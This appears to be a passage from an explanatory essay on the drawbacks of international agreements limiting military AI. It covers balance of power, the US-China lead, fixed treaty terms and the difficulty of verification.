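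*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises the general case against arms control. Critics argue that transparency can expose military weaknesses and that no treaty removes the conflict of interests that made the states rivals. Some add that limits can make war more likely by upsetting a balance of power that had restrained both sides. This could be true if one state depended on better AI to deter a larger army. A cap on new training would upset that balance less than a ban on military AI, because both armed forces could keep using their existing models. It would still hurt a state that expected its next model to be much better than its rival's.

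That state is currently the United States. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and MIRI's researchers admit that their agreement would give up the American lead. Other drawbacks they list are lost benefits from AI, costs to industry and the risk of leaking sensitive information. McGuire observes that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both governments therefore have a reason to keep going.

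A limit could also outlast the danger it was meant to address. Finke examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set conditions for ending once it had succeeded. Finke proposes a fixed term, during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely resume. A fixed term would make it easier for sceptics to sign, but developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend the term preparing to race again.

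Another obstacle, according to War on the Rocks, is that governments don't know how much military advantage AI will bring, so they are reluctant to accept constraints on it. Waiting to learn more before agreeing to a limit could be reasonable, but it would make the limit harder to check. If training efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, the number of chips that inspectors can safely ignore falls by two thirds each year.
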